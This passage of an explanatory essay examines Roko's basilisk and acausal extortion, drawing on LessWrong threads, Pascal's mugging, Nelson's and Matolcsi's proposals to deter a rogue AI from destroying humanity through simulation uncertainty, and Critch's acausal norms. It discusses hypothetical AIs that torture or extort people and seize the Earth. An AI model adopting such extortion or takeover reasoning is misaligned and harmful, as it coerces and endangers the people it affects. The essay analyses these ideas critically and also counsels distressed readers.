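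Raemon thinks that making a specific deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, which might take a brain the size of a planet. In Raemon's words, "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." Raemon adds that anyone with a brain that large would probably also know how to find trading partners that don't extort people. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled someone asking Soares whether a superintelligence could reduce the chance that punishment was worthwhile to below something like one in 10²⁴. Soares answered flatly that it could.

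### Whether a rough prediction is enough

The user who started the 2025 discussion suspected that a detailed prediction was unnecessary. Yudkowsky had apparently once suggested cooperating with a paperclip-maker from another universe in a prisoner's dilemma, and if a rough idea of the other side is enough for cooperation, it might be enough for blackmail. The user also pointed out that people who can't predict a chess program's moves still know it would give up a pawn before a queen. The 2026 post adds that whether a superintelligence punishes people depends on one short argument, not on the rest of its mind, and that a human can follow this argument too. The human and the AI would then reach the same conclusion, like two calculators working out the same sum.

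Such influence could be possible even if people can predict the AI only roughly. Suppose Alice helps whenever she expects the AI to punish her for not helping, and she expects this 51% of the time if the AI would punish her and 49% of the time if it is bluffing. Being sincere makes her two percentage points more likely to help, but the AI then has to punish her 49% of the time. This is worthwhile if her help is worth more than about 25 times the resources used to punish her. Punishing one person might take very few of a superintelligence's resources, but one person's help is usually worth little to it too.

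It is hard to see where even those two percentage points would come from. The chess forecast is about what the program prefers, and people can guess an AI's preferences in the same rough way. The AI would like to exist and to keep its resources, so the rough forecast favours a bluff.

A shared argument is more promising, because if Alice and the AI really worked through the same one, their conclusions would depend on the same computation. The 2026 post considers an AI that works through the human's argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. The post replies that if the AI can rationally ignore the result, the human was wrong to think the argument sound. This is true, but humans could easily misjudge whether an argument is sound. Alice can work out what seems to follow from a few premises, but not what a far more capable reasoner would conclude after considering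 everything she has missed.

People disagree about which decision theory a future AI would follow. The LessWrong user tailcalled argued that an AI that starts with CDT would want to become an agent that keeps acausal bargains, but only bargains that start after the change, because under CDT it can't affect anything earlier. Such an AI, on this argument, would never punish people for what they did before it existed. The 2025 questioner replied that the AI might have learned timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory does not mean adopting it.

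One commenter on the 2026 post suggested that someone could make progress by writing, in code or pseudocode, an agent that reasons itself into believing it is a victim of acausal blackmail, and then checking every step. This would include checking whether it is rational for the agent to believe that the blackmailer's world exists in all its detail and, if there are many such worlds, whether events in one of them should matter enough to change what the agent does here.

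The person who started the older thread accepted that humans can't predict a superintelligence, and so imagined an alien no cleverer than a human, with an obedient superintelligence that simulates other worlds for it. The alien sees someone thinking about this possibility and threatens to torture copies of her unless she does what it wants. One commenter replied that people struggle to predict other humans, let alone aliens they know nothing about. Another asked what the alien wanted, and was told it could be anything, even for her to order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. But if she doesn't know which flavour the alien wants, she can't obey, and the alien gains nothing by threatening her.

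These arguments do not rule out acausal threats between AIs. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs existed and the argument no longer applied.

### Rival influencers

Even if Alice could predict one basilisk, another might punish her for obeying it, just as a rival god might punish someone who accepted Pascal's wager and worshipped the wrong god. In the 2025 discussion, a user called interstice imagined two AIs that hate each other and both want to exist, so the second would torture anyone who helped the first. Another participant added an AI that punishes people for wasting time on such questions, and one that rewards them for it with coupons for unlimited free ice cream.

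Whether rivals cancel out depends on how likely each is. Alice still loses 10 if she helps and 100 if she is punished. Let p be the probability that a basilisk will exist and punish her if she refuses, and r the probability that a rival will exist and punish her if she helps. She loses 10 + 100r on average by helping and 100p by refusing, so helping is better only if p is more than ten percentage points higher than r.

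| Basilisk (p) | Rival (r) | Average loss if she helps | Average loss if she refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10 | 20 | Help |
| 20% | 5% | 15 | 20 | Help |
| 20% | 15% | 25 | 20 | Refuse |
| 20% | 20% | 30 | 20 | Refuse |

The rival can be somewhat less likely than the basilisk and still make refusing better, because she loses something by helping even if nobody punishes her. With harsher punishments, this margin almost disappears. If she would lose 1,000,000 from either punishment, helping is better whenever the basilisk is more likely than the rival by more than 0.001 percentage points. At p = 1% and r = 0.99%, her expected loss is 9,910 if she helps and 10,000 if she refuses. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to a hundredth of a percentage point, so she can't use the calculation to decide. A commenter on *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a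 paperclip maximizer?* made this complaint about all arguments that resemble Pascal's wager.

### Whether the possibilities are equally likely

The 2025 questioner denied that an AI is as likely to punish people for building it as for not building it, and argued that almost any AI would want to exist, since it can achieve little otherwise. A god who punishes belief is as easy to imagine as one who rewards it, but an AI that punishes its builders would be very odd. The original basilisk is also the best known, so more people might respond to it.

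But a rival only has to object to a competitor's existence, not its own. Interstice pointed out that making one possible AI more likely makes another less likely. An AI that wants to exist therefore has a reason to discourage people from building a different one, and the desire to exist makes rivals more likely too. Interstice also thought that an AI's fame among a few largely clueless humans would have very little effect on which AI they end up building.

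The questioner then suggested that AIs without human values might act together, since they would all gain if frightened people helped to build them, whatever their goals. The 2026 post adds that agents able to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate, and so could make one joint threat instead of many conflicting ones. Interstice saw no reason for these AIs to be allies, since they would probably differ from one another as much as from humans. AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group. The post acknowledges that an AI might have to worry about friendly AIs elsewhere. If torturing humans would lead other AIs to take a millionth of its territory, the threat would be worthwhile only if it gained the AI at least that much. Cooperating AIs might also settle on norms against extortion.

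The reply shows that the possibilities need not cancel exactly, but not which way the remaining difference points. Alice would need to know the direction before she could act on the difference.

The person who started the older thread was not reassured by the idea of rival agents, because with enough of them, one would torture her whatever she did. One commenter answered that it is just as easy to imagine gods who reward everyone or gods who do nothing. If these were each as common as gods who torture, two thirds of the possibilities would be good or neutral. The commenter conceded that nobody knows the real proportions for aliens with AIs.

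A better answer is that rivals change what each influencer has to gain. If conflicting threats leave Alice no more likely to help either the basilisk or its rival, neither has a reason to punish her. This would not deter an agent that tortures people for its own satisfaction, but such an agent isn't trying to influence her, and giving in would not appease it.

### When sirens' promises conflict

Suppose two sirens each offer Alice a reward of 15 for help that would require her to give up 10. Each is 80% likely to exist and deliver the reward, and she can help only one. Helping either gains her 15 × 0.8 − 10 = 2 on average. The second siren gives her a choice but doesn't remove her reason to help, just as an investor choosing between two good companies still has a reason to invest.

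The promises cancel only if the second siren pays her for not helping the first. She then gains 12 on average by doing nothing and only 2 by helping. Helping would be better only if the first siren's probability of paying exceeded the second's by more than two thirds. Even if the first were certain to pay, she would do better not to help if the second had more than a one-in-three chance of paying.

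A siren could also offset a basilisk's threat. At p = 20% and without a siren, Alice loses 20 on average by refusing and 10 by helping, so she helps. If a siren is 80% likely to reward her with 15 for refusing, her average loss from refusing falls to 8. This is less than she loses by helping, so she no longer has a reason to help.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described a related puzzle in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger resembles a siren rather than a basilisk, because he offers Pascal a reward, eventually promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. However small a probability the victim gives to the story, the mugger can name a number large enough to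 outweigh it.

One solution is to assign lower probabilities to larger claims. Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger can kill 1,000 people, and one in a thousand trillion that he can kill a million. The expected number of deaths is a billionth in both cases, so he gains nothing by naming the larger number. The economist Robin Hanson defended this approach on the grounds that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Yudkowsky objected that someone who applied this rule strictly would have to disbelieve even overwhelming evidence of being in such a position. Another solution is to limit how much any outcome can matter.

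The 2025 questioner thought the basilisk was a different problem because people expect superintelligent AI, whereas nobody expects to meet a wizard from outside the universe. The questioner estimated that a person's response could change the chance of something terrible by more than one in 1,000. Another participant guessed one in ten billion, give or take a factor of 100. A future AI would need a good enough record of someone's brain to recreate her, would have to consider this worth doing, and would then have to choose torture over every other use of the simulation, even though she could no longer affect anything.

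Suppose Alice loses 10 by helping. On the first estimate, giving in is worthwhile if the punishment is worse than 10,000, so she faces a serious but ordinary risk. On the second, the punishment must be worse than 100 billion, which is close to a Pascal's mugging. Both people had thought about the question, yet their estimates differ by a factor of ten million, which suggests that neither had much evidence.

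The 2026 post suggests that even a tiny probability of sufficiently painful torture is too high. This is a form of Pascal's mugging. A commenter replied that a terrible outcome must be likely enough, as well as bad enough, to outweigh everything else. Anyone who rejects this can be exploited by any stranger who threatens a large enough harm.

### Nelson's proposal to deter hostile AIs

Humans might be better suited to exerting this kind of influence than to receiving it. In 2007, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter a hostile AI. He imagined two futures for 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware.

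Nelson proposed to promise publicly that, if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI with all the observations the rogue would have had. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it relented. A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet and could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

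Suppose the rogue AI has a 99.9% chance of finishing its calculation if it really takes over the Earth and a 99% chance if it behaves. If it has a probability s of being the copy, taking over succeeds with a probability of 99.9% × (1 − s), so behaving is better when s is more than about 0.9%. The promise is effective because taking over the Earth adds so little to the AI's chance of finishing. An AI that always wanted more paperclips would be harder to deter.

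Nelson also suggested an "Open Promise", which people would make without specifying its contents. After a friendly AI arrived, it would work out which promise would have helped most, and people would carry that one out. Keeping the promise should use no more than about 0.001% of their resources, and the promise should improve humanity's prospects by at least that proportion, for instance by cutting the chance of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. Nobody would have to do anything blatantly unethical, such as hurting simulated beings.

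The knowledge obstacle is much smaller in this direction. The rogue AI can read what people promised and study how well they keep their word, so much of the influence is ordinary causal influence, but the AI still has to believe them. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's list of ways the plan might fail, includes people losing interest in their promise once they are safe, or keeping it in some token and useless way. Simulating the AI might also take too much computation, or the AI might escape. It might have a policy of ignoring coercion. Other reasons for thinking it was in a simulation, such as rival simulators, might matter more to it than Nelson's. He also observed that humans never change their behaviour because of arguments that they may be living in a simulation, and that other minds might be the same.

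One commenter on the proposal predicted a commitment race, in which the AI could make itself unable to understand such promises before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would then find that it had already made this change. Another commenter replied that the simulators could switch off the copy anyway, which would remove the AI's reason to make the change.

The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case in 2004, in which Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he might be the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

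Alexey Turchin later developed Nelson's idea in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he addressed to any AI that might read it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes a version of King's plan to reward simulated AIs for sparing humanity. Each AI that spared the humans would get ten real planets, but it would have to commit to sparing them before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation.

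An AI that spares humanity gives up one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should accept the bargain if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than one in eleven. A larger reward would lower this threshold. Matolcsi wrote the post partly so that a future AI would find it and take it as evidence that people meant to keep the bargain.

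Soares objected that humanity's chance of building an aligned AI may be far too small for the bargain to work. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humans in the worlds where it happened could hardly buy one star for those in the other worlds, even with everything they owned. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and argues that the AI should in any case consider humanity's chances as they stood 200 years ago as well as now. He accepts that the bargain is bad for someone who cares only about the total good in all possible worlds, since it gives up several planets to save one. He would make it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

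### People distressed by the idea

Raemon wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* because, about once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is frightened of Roko's basilisk or something like it. Other users explain why it doesn't work, but the newcomer thinks of a case their explanations didn't cover and starts worrying again. Raemon suspects that many of these people are in an anxiety loop that further argument prolongs, or were already anxious for some other reason.

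The person who started the older thread recognised this description but said that recognising it didn't help, and asked for concrete arguments. A moderator compared this to a depressed person giving a reason why life is bad and still being depressed after a friend disproves it.

Roko's argument depends on all its premises, so people who reject different ones still agree that it fails. Their disagreement about why it fails, which the 2026 post emphasises, is therefore less alarming than it may seem. In the 2025 discussion, interstice advised falling back on common sense when an abstract argument is frightening and hard to evaluate. The questioner answered that common sense is a poor guide to things humans did not evolve to deal with, but the same is true of fear.

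Raemon argues against thinking about acausal extortion in detail, because doing so exposes people to it if it is dangerous and wastes their time if it isn't. People who worry that this advice comes too late for them are not useful targets just because they have thought about the basilisk a great deal. Someone can spend months imagining an AI without getting any better at telling whether it would bluff.

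Raemon suggests getting enough sleep and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if necessary, seeing friends, and finding something else interesting to think about. A therapist may help, and so may a psychiatrist, since Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in over 30% of cases that last more than a month. Raemon also suggests asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person, to understand it well enough to move on. Raemon presents all of this as guesswork, having never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. However, Raemon knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without fearing extortion, and who mostly get on with their jobs, go hiking and make music.

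## Whether basilisks and sirens are compatible with human values

Roko's AI would torture people out of benevolence, because the lives saved by its arriving sooner were supposed to outweigh the suffering of the people it tortured. His argument therefore needs both a suitable decision theory and a moral theory on which total benefits and harms determine what is right.

### Adding up the lives

Suppose that 10,000 people understand the threat, and that the AI arrives a day sooner for every 1,000 of them who help. At 150,000 deaths a day, each helper saves 150 lives. The AI punishes everyone in the group who refuses, and each punishment is as bad as 100 deaths. The table compares this policy with punishing nobody.

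| Helpers if the AI will punish refusers | Helpers if it won't | Lives saved by the policy | Harm to refusers, in deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | +200,000 |
| 6,000 | 5,900 | 15,000 | 400,000 | −385,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 800,000 | −800,000 |
| 1,500 | 2,000 | −75,000 | 850,000 | −925,000 |

The policy does more good than harm only in the first row. In the second, people can barely tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one. With 6,000 helpers, the policy breaks even only if about 2,667 of them would not have helped a bluffer. In the last row, the threat drives people away.

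A utilitarian AI that follows CDT would count only the harm of its punishments, since they come too late to cause anyone to help. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* therefore took Roko's target to be utilitarianism combined with a decision theory that counts acausal effects.

A benevolent AI would also compare punishing with rewarding. Suppose it gives each helper something worth as much as one life, using resources that could have saved ten. Each reward is then a net loss of nine lives, or 54,000 lives if 6,000 people help. Even after that loss, the policy has a net gain of 546,000 lives, compared with 200,000 for the threat. It breaks even if the help of just 360 people depends on the AI's sincerity. Unless threats bring in far more help than rewards do, an AI that cared only about the total would choose to be a siren.

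Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by imagining AIs that compete for helpers. One adds a reward to the punishment, the next asks for less in return, and the last drops the punishment, because most people would rather support an AI that hurts nobody. Someone replied that the competitors would promise more than they meant to give.

### What humanity would want on reflection

Even if torture would increase total welfare, the AI in Roko's post might not choose it, because the AI was supposed to pursue CEV, and humanity might not, on reflection, want to maximise total welfare. One commenter summarised Roko's argument as saying that utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good, that CEV is utilitarian, and that CEV is therefore dangerous. This assumes that CEV is utilitarian, but people who knew more might still want some things never to happen to anyone, whatever the effect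 on total welfare.

Yudkowsky denied that an AI like Roko's could be called friendly or even utilitarian, because torture and blackmail are themselves contrary to common human values. He treated this as obvious and gave little argument for it. His 2004 proposal for CEV helps his case, since it has the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and makes it easier for objections to block an action than for support to start one. The people facing torture would presumably object, as would many others.

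But people have often approved of terrible punishments. Crowds watched public executions, and many believers have thought eternal hell was just. Yudkowsky has to assume that people would no longer want cruelty if they understood more. Nobody has worked out what even one person would want with that greater understanding.

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky also suggested that a friendly AI would work against blackmailers. If someone did change her behaviour because of acausal blackmail, the AI could cancel out the effects. Blackmailers elsewhere would then gain nothing from her obedience and have no reason to threaten her.

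### Harming people as a means

Many people reject the idea that a good enough total can justify anything. Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and later philosophers have used cases about runaway trolleys to work out what this forbids. Someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one does not need the one to be there, because the five would still survive if that person jumped clear. Roko's AI, by contrast, needs its victims to suffer, because the prospect of their suffering frightens people into helping. On a view that forbids using people in this way, the 600,000 lives in the first row of the table don't make the policy acceptable.

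A defender could answer that the refusers deserve punishment, but this would be true only if they had done something wrong and the punishment were proportionate to it. Some moral philosophers think that people ought to give away nearly as much as Roko's AI demanded, but it doesn't follow that those who keep more deserve torture. And if the AI punishes a simulation that is a different person from the person who refused, it tortures someone who only remembers refusing.

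Commenters on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* disagreed about whether the case adds anything to the trolley problem. One thought it did, because people usually picture themselves beside the switch, while the basilisk puts them on the track. Another replied that not wanting to be tortured is a reason to oppose building a utilitarian AI, but isn't evidence that utilitarianism is false. Someone at gunpoint would also prefer that the gunman not be a utilitarian who had calculated that the world would be happier without her. The second commenter seems right. The objection about using people as a means is stronger because a person can accept it even when she is in no danger.

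### What the people affected could agree to

A policy might be acceptable if everyone it affects could agree to it. Whether it meets this standard depends on what they know when they agree and how one weighs their objections.

The economist John Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. In the first row of the table, assuming a population of 8 billion, the policy has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of saving her and a 1 in 2 million chance of punishing her. Even if the punishment is as bad as 100 deaths, the risk of it is only as bad as a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying, so she accepts the policy. Harsanyi's test gives the same answer as adding up the lives, and it fails in the same way when the policy changes few people's choices.

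T. M. Scanlon judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. He compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them together. Someone facing a punishment as bad as 100 deaths has a stronger objection than any one person who would die because the AI came later, so she can reasonably reject the policy of punishment. Critics object that this test gives too little weight to numbers, since it seems to favour sparing one person torture over saving a million lives. This is a serious problem for the theory, but a milder version that gives some weight to numbers could still protect the refusers when kinder policies that use fewer resources would work.

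### When a reward is wrong

A siren's rewards don't directly harm anyone, but they can still be wrong. In *Strings Attached*, the political theorist Ruth Grant judges incentives by their purpose, by whether people respond to them voluntarily, and by their effect on people's character. An offer can fail the test of purpose even if both parties are happy with it, as when someone hires a killer. The siren that wanted to flood a valley fails the same test, because each villager it rewards harms all the others.

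Philosophers disagree about offers that harm no third party. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for an operation that a poor woman's child needs to survive, on the condition that the woman becomes his mistress. The offer makes her better off, and she may accept it after careful thought, but he is exploiting her. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer argued that people commonly take unfair advantage of others in deals that benefit both sides and that both consent to, such as charging a stranded driver a huge sum for a tow.

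If it is permissible to drive past the driver, it is odd that offering him an expensive tow, which he prefers, should be wrong. One answer is that driving past was not permissible either, because he was in danger and helping would have been easy. The same reasoning applies to a benevolent AI that can cure everyone but offers the cure only to those who helped to build it. If it owes everyone the cure, its offer is a threat on a moral baseline, because it withholds what people are entitled to. To be a siren without doing wrong, it has to reward its helpers with something it doesn't already owe them.

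The reward also has to come from somewhere. Giving 6,000 early donors a few extra years of life might use little of a rich world's resources, but keeping a promise of half the universe would leave much less for everyone else, including people who were too young or too poor to help.

An offer may also be manipulative. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. A siren fits this description if it offers whisky to a recovering alcoholic because it knows he will give in to a craving, even if it tells him the truth. A siren that offers the retired engineer ten healthy years does not fit it, since she can consider the offer calmly and still want to accept.

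Very large rewards are harder to judge. Committees that review medical research worry that high payments may lead volunteers to overlook risks. Similarly, a siren could promise billions of years of happiness because it expected people to stop thinking about how unlikely it was to deliver. A large reward isn't manipulative unless the siren is relying on that mistake.

### Why agents might oppose utility-function inverters

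An inverter threatens to bring about whatever its target most wants to prevent. In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky wrote that he does not try to work out how to invert other agents' values to threaten them. He guessed that children in his fictional civilisation, dath ilan, would learn to destroy all utility-function inverters but never to invert the inverters' own values in return. His reason was that nobody should want reality to fill up with such agents.

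This comment is about a made-up world, but a simple calculation shows how a ban on threats could appeal to selfish agents. Suppose, as with Alice and Bob, that a successful threat moves 10 from the victim to the threatener, and that when a threat fails, the victim loses 100 and the threatener loses 1. If one threat in ten fails, the threatener gains 8.9 on average and the victim loses 19. An agent that is equally likely to be either loses about 5 per encounter on average, so it would favour a ban. It should favour one whenever its chance of being the victim is above 32%.

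An inverter can do far more damage than that. If the victim loses 10,000 when a threat fails, and one in ten threats still fails, an agent should want a ban even if its chance of being the victim is only 0.9%. Frightening threats probably fail less often, but even if only one in a hundred failed, an agent should want a ban if its chance of being the victim were about 8%. Agents that agree about almost nothing else could therefore agree to ban inverters, if each thinks it might one day face one stronger than itself.

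The second half of the rule forbids inverting the inverters, because police who tortured whatever an inverter loves would become inverters themselves. They can stop an inverter by destroying it instead. The rule is still hard to enforce, because the police need to know an agent's motives to tell whether it is an inverter. Police who disagree could also end up at war with each other, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did because they defined bullying differently.

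Inverters are an awkward problem for anyone who wants an AI to share human values. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, considers an AI that contains an exact description of everything humans value. If that AI can be extorted, the most effective threat against it is the worst possible outcome by human standards. Extorters would have no reason to make that threat against an AI that wanted only paperclips, because they would threaten its paperclips instead.

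The page therefore recommends that early AIs carry out limited tasks and never contain a full account of human values, especially of fates worse than death. The people labelling examples for such an AI could give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". An extorter who studied the AI would then find nothing that it ranked as worse than ordinary destruction.

One reader objected that this AI would have no preference between everyone's death and something much worse, and would never let a person in agony die. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people want without learning what they dread, because wanting something means preferring it to an alternative. A humane AI may therefore have to know what would hurt people most, and would need some other protection against extortion.

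### Critch's case for ordinary norms

Yudkowsky's rule covers one especially nasty tactic. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that agents reasoning about one another from a distance would settle on much broader norms, many of which would look familiar to humans.

Stories about acausal trade often have one civilisation simulate another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks that agents would do better to write arguments about each other, because an argument can refer to itself without going on forever. He points to a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone in some group keeps a certain norm. Suppose each member follows the rule "keep the norm if one can prove that x would be true if it were provable". The proof that they all keep it has six steps:

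1. If x is true, then it is also true that "if x is provable, x is true".
2. So if x is provable, the statement in quotation marks is provable too.
3. By the members' rule, if that statement is provable, x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, x is true.
5. Step 4 is the statement in quotation marks, and these steps have just proved it.
6. By the members' rule again, x is true.

The proof doesn't require agents to simulate each other. But it works for any norm, including "always obey the strongest", so it can't show which norms agents would choose.

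Critch relies on what a large population of agents would find easy to agree on. He thinks a civilisation should consider what the whole "acausal economy" values instead of looking for individual partners, some of whom might behave like basilisks. Civilisations could also shape that economy's norms by refusing certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes. In his view, moral philosophers have been doing something like this for centuries when they ask what anyone in their position ought to do.

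The norms he considers most likely concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He extends this to minds and civilisations. If someone lets another agent influence her beliefs, the agent should give her true and helpful ones, and a civilisation should not fill distant regions with its copies or ideas uninvited. A basilisk breaks such norms when it tortures people, and a siren breaks them if it lies about its reward.

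Humans often treat one another badly despite having the norms, and Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them.

A follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), makes the idea more precise. He imagines asking a vast range of beings from successful civilisations whether something is good or bad, with all of them trying to give the most common answer. There is a short argument that stealing is bad, because any complex group needs stable expectations about who controls what, but no short argument that it is good. The beings can all see this difference and expect the others to see it, so they converge on "bad". By similar reasoning, he concludes that they would call it bad to threaten another civilisation for its resources, and good to trade for mutual benefit.

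These answers favour honest sirens over basilisks, but each holds only with all else equal, so a trade that benefits both sides can still be bad if it hurts bystanders. Beings can also recognise the common answer without acting on it. Critch mentions communities where everyone knew they were expected to call sex before marriage "bad", but most people had it anyway.

### Agents with little to fear

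A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agreed with much of it but doubted that the norms would resemble human morality so closely. The reviewer argued that human philosophers have human biases, and that most civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown on Earth. The reviewer also thought that Critch had little mathematical support for the emphasis on boundaries, and that searching for proofs about other agents would be impractical outside toy examples.

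Unequal power is a more serious difficulty. As the reviewer pointed out, people are often nice to others because others may then be nice in return, and an agent with little to fear from others has less reason to care. In the calculation about threats, an agent with a 5% chance of being the victim would oppose the worst inverters but willingly make ordinary threats. Humans would be much weaker than a superintelligence.

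Gauthier ran into this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from bargains between self-interested agents. He accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside such a morality because they have too little to offer. Many readers took this as a reason to reject the theory. The theory also seems to give the wrong explanation of why cruelty is bad, since torturing a stranger is wrong because of what it does to the stranger, whether or not the torturer loses a trading partner.

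Commenters on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* raised several versions of the objection. Wei Dai described a civilisation that has conquered its planet and consists of countless agents serving one central superintelligence. The agents take resources from one another and shut one another down whenever it is efficient, so they might never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch answered that his claim is about what beings would say if they were trying to agree, and doesn't assume that they are trying. This protects the claim from the objection but makes it less useful to anyone hoping for mercy from that civilisation.

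Another commenter doubted that norms which make sense between agents of roughly similar power would protect grass. A third proposed that the common answer would be to approve of exploiting powerless beings. Critch replied that sentient beings would favour mercy as a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. He was less sure of this than of the norm against stealing. The commenter pointed out that nobody from elsewhere has come to stop the suffering on Earth.

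The insurance argument is Critch's best answer, and it has some force even for a superintelligence, which can't be sure that nothing stronger exists. But the argument works only if a stronger agent would treat the superintelligence better for having spared humans. If the stronger agent regards humans as humans regard grass, it may not care what happened to them. The reviewer suggested a worse possibility, that humans have already shown by their treatment of animals that they don't deserve cooperation.

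### Lawful punishment and deterrence

An agent with good values may still make threats, as humane people sometimes do. Every state, for example, threatens to fine or imprison those who break its laws, and most citizens approve.

In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn based the right to punish on the right to threaten punishment. He thought that people may protect themselves with fences that injure intruders, and that they may also set up a device that automatically penalizes anyone who attacks them, as long as they give warning and the penalty isn't excessive. If they may set up the device, they may also make the threat and carry it out themselves. On this view, a threat is justified when it protects people from someone who would violate their rights.

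Someone who declines to fund AI research violates nobody's rights in this sense. The closest legal comparisons are taxes and laws that require bystanders to help in an emergency. But legislators publish those laws, courts hear the defence, and the penalties are limited. Roko's AI would punish people under a rule that they had to guess and that demanded nearly everything they could spare.

Legal punishment can also prevent future crimes, so a judge who follows CDT can have good reason to punish. Kant described a case where this reason disappears. The people of an island decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and he held that they must first execute the last murderer in prison. An islander who cares only about future consequences would let the murderer live. One who follows FDT might execute him if the policy of executing murderers had deterred earlier murders, and Kant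 would execute him because he thought the murderer deserved it. Roko's AI is in the islanders' position because it will never need to be created again, but the people it would punish are not murderers.

A humane agent also has trouble making a cruel threat believable. Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, argued in 1978 that it might be right to intend a terrible retaliation to prevent a war, although carrying it out would be wrong. A thoroughly good person could not form that intention without first becoming worse. Similarly, people who knew that an AI was humane would not expect it to torture them, so it would gain nothing by threatening to. Its builders could make the threat credible only by giving it worse values.

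This problem doesn't arise for threats a decent agent could carry out. A humane AI could believably promise to stop an attacker, or to switch off its simulation of a hostile AI that tried to destroy humanity, as Nelson proposed. It could even fine people who didn't do their share of something everyone needed, if they had known about the rule and had some say in it.
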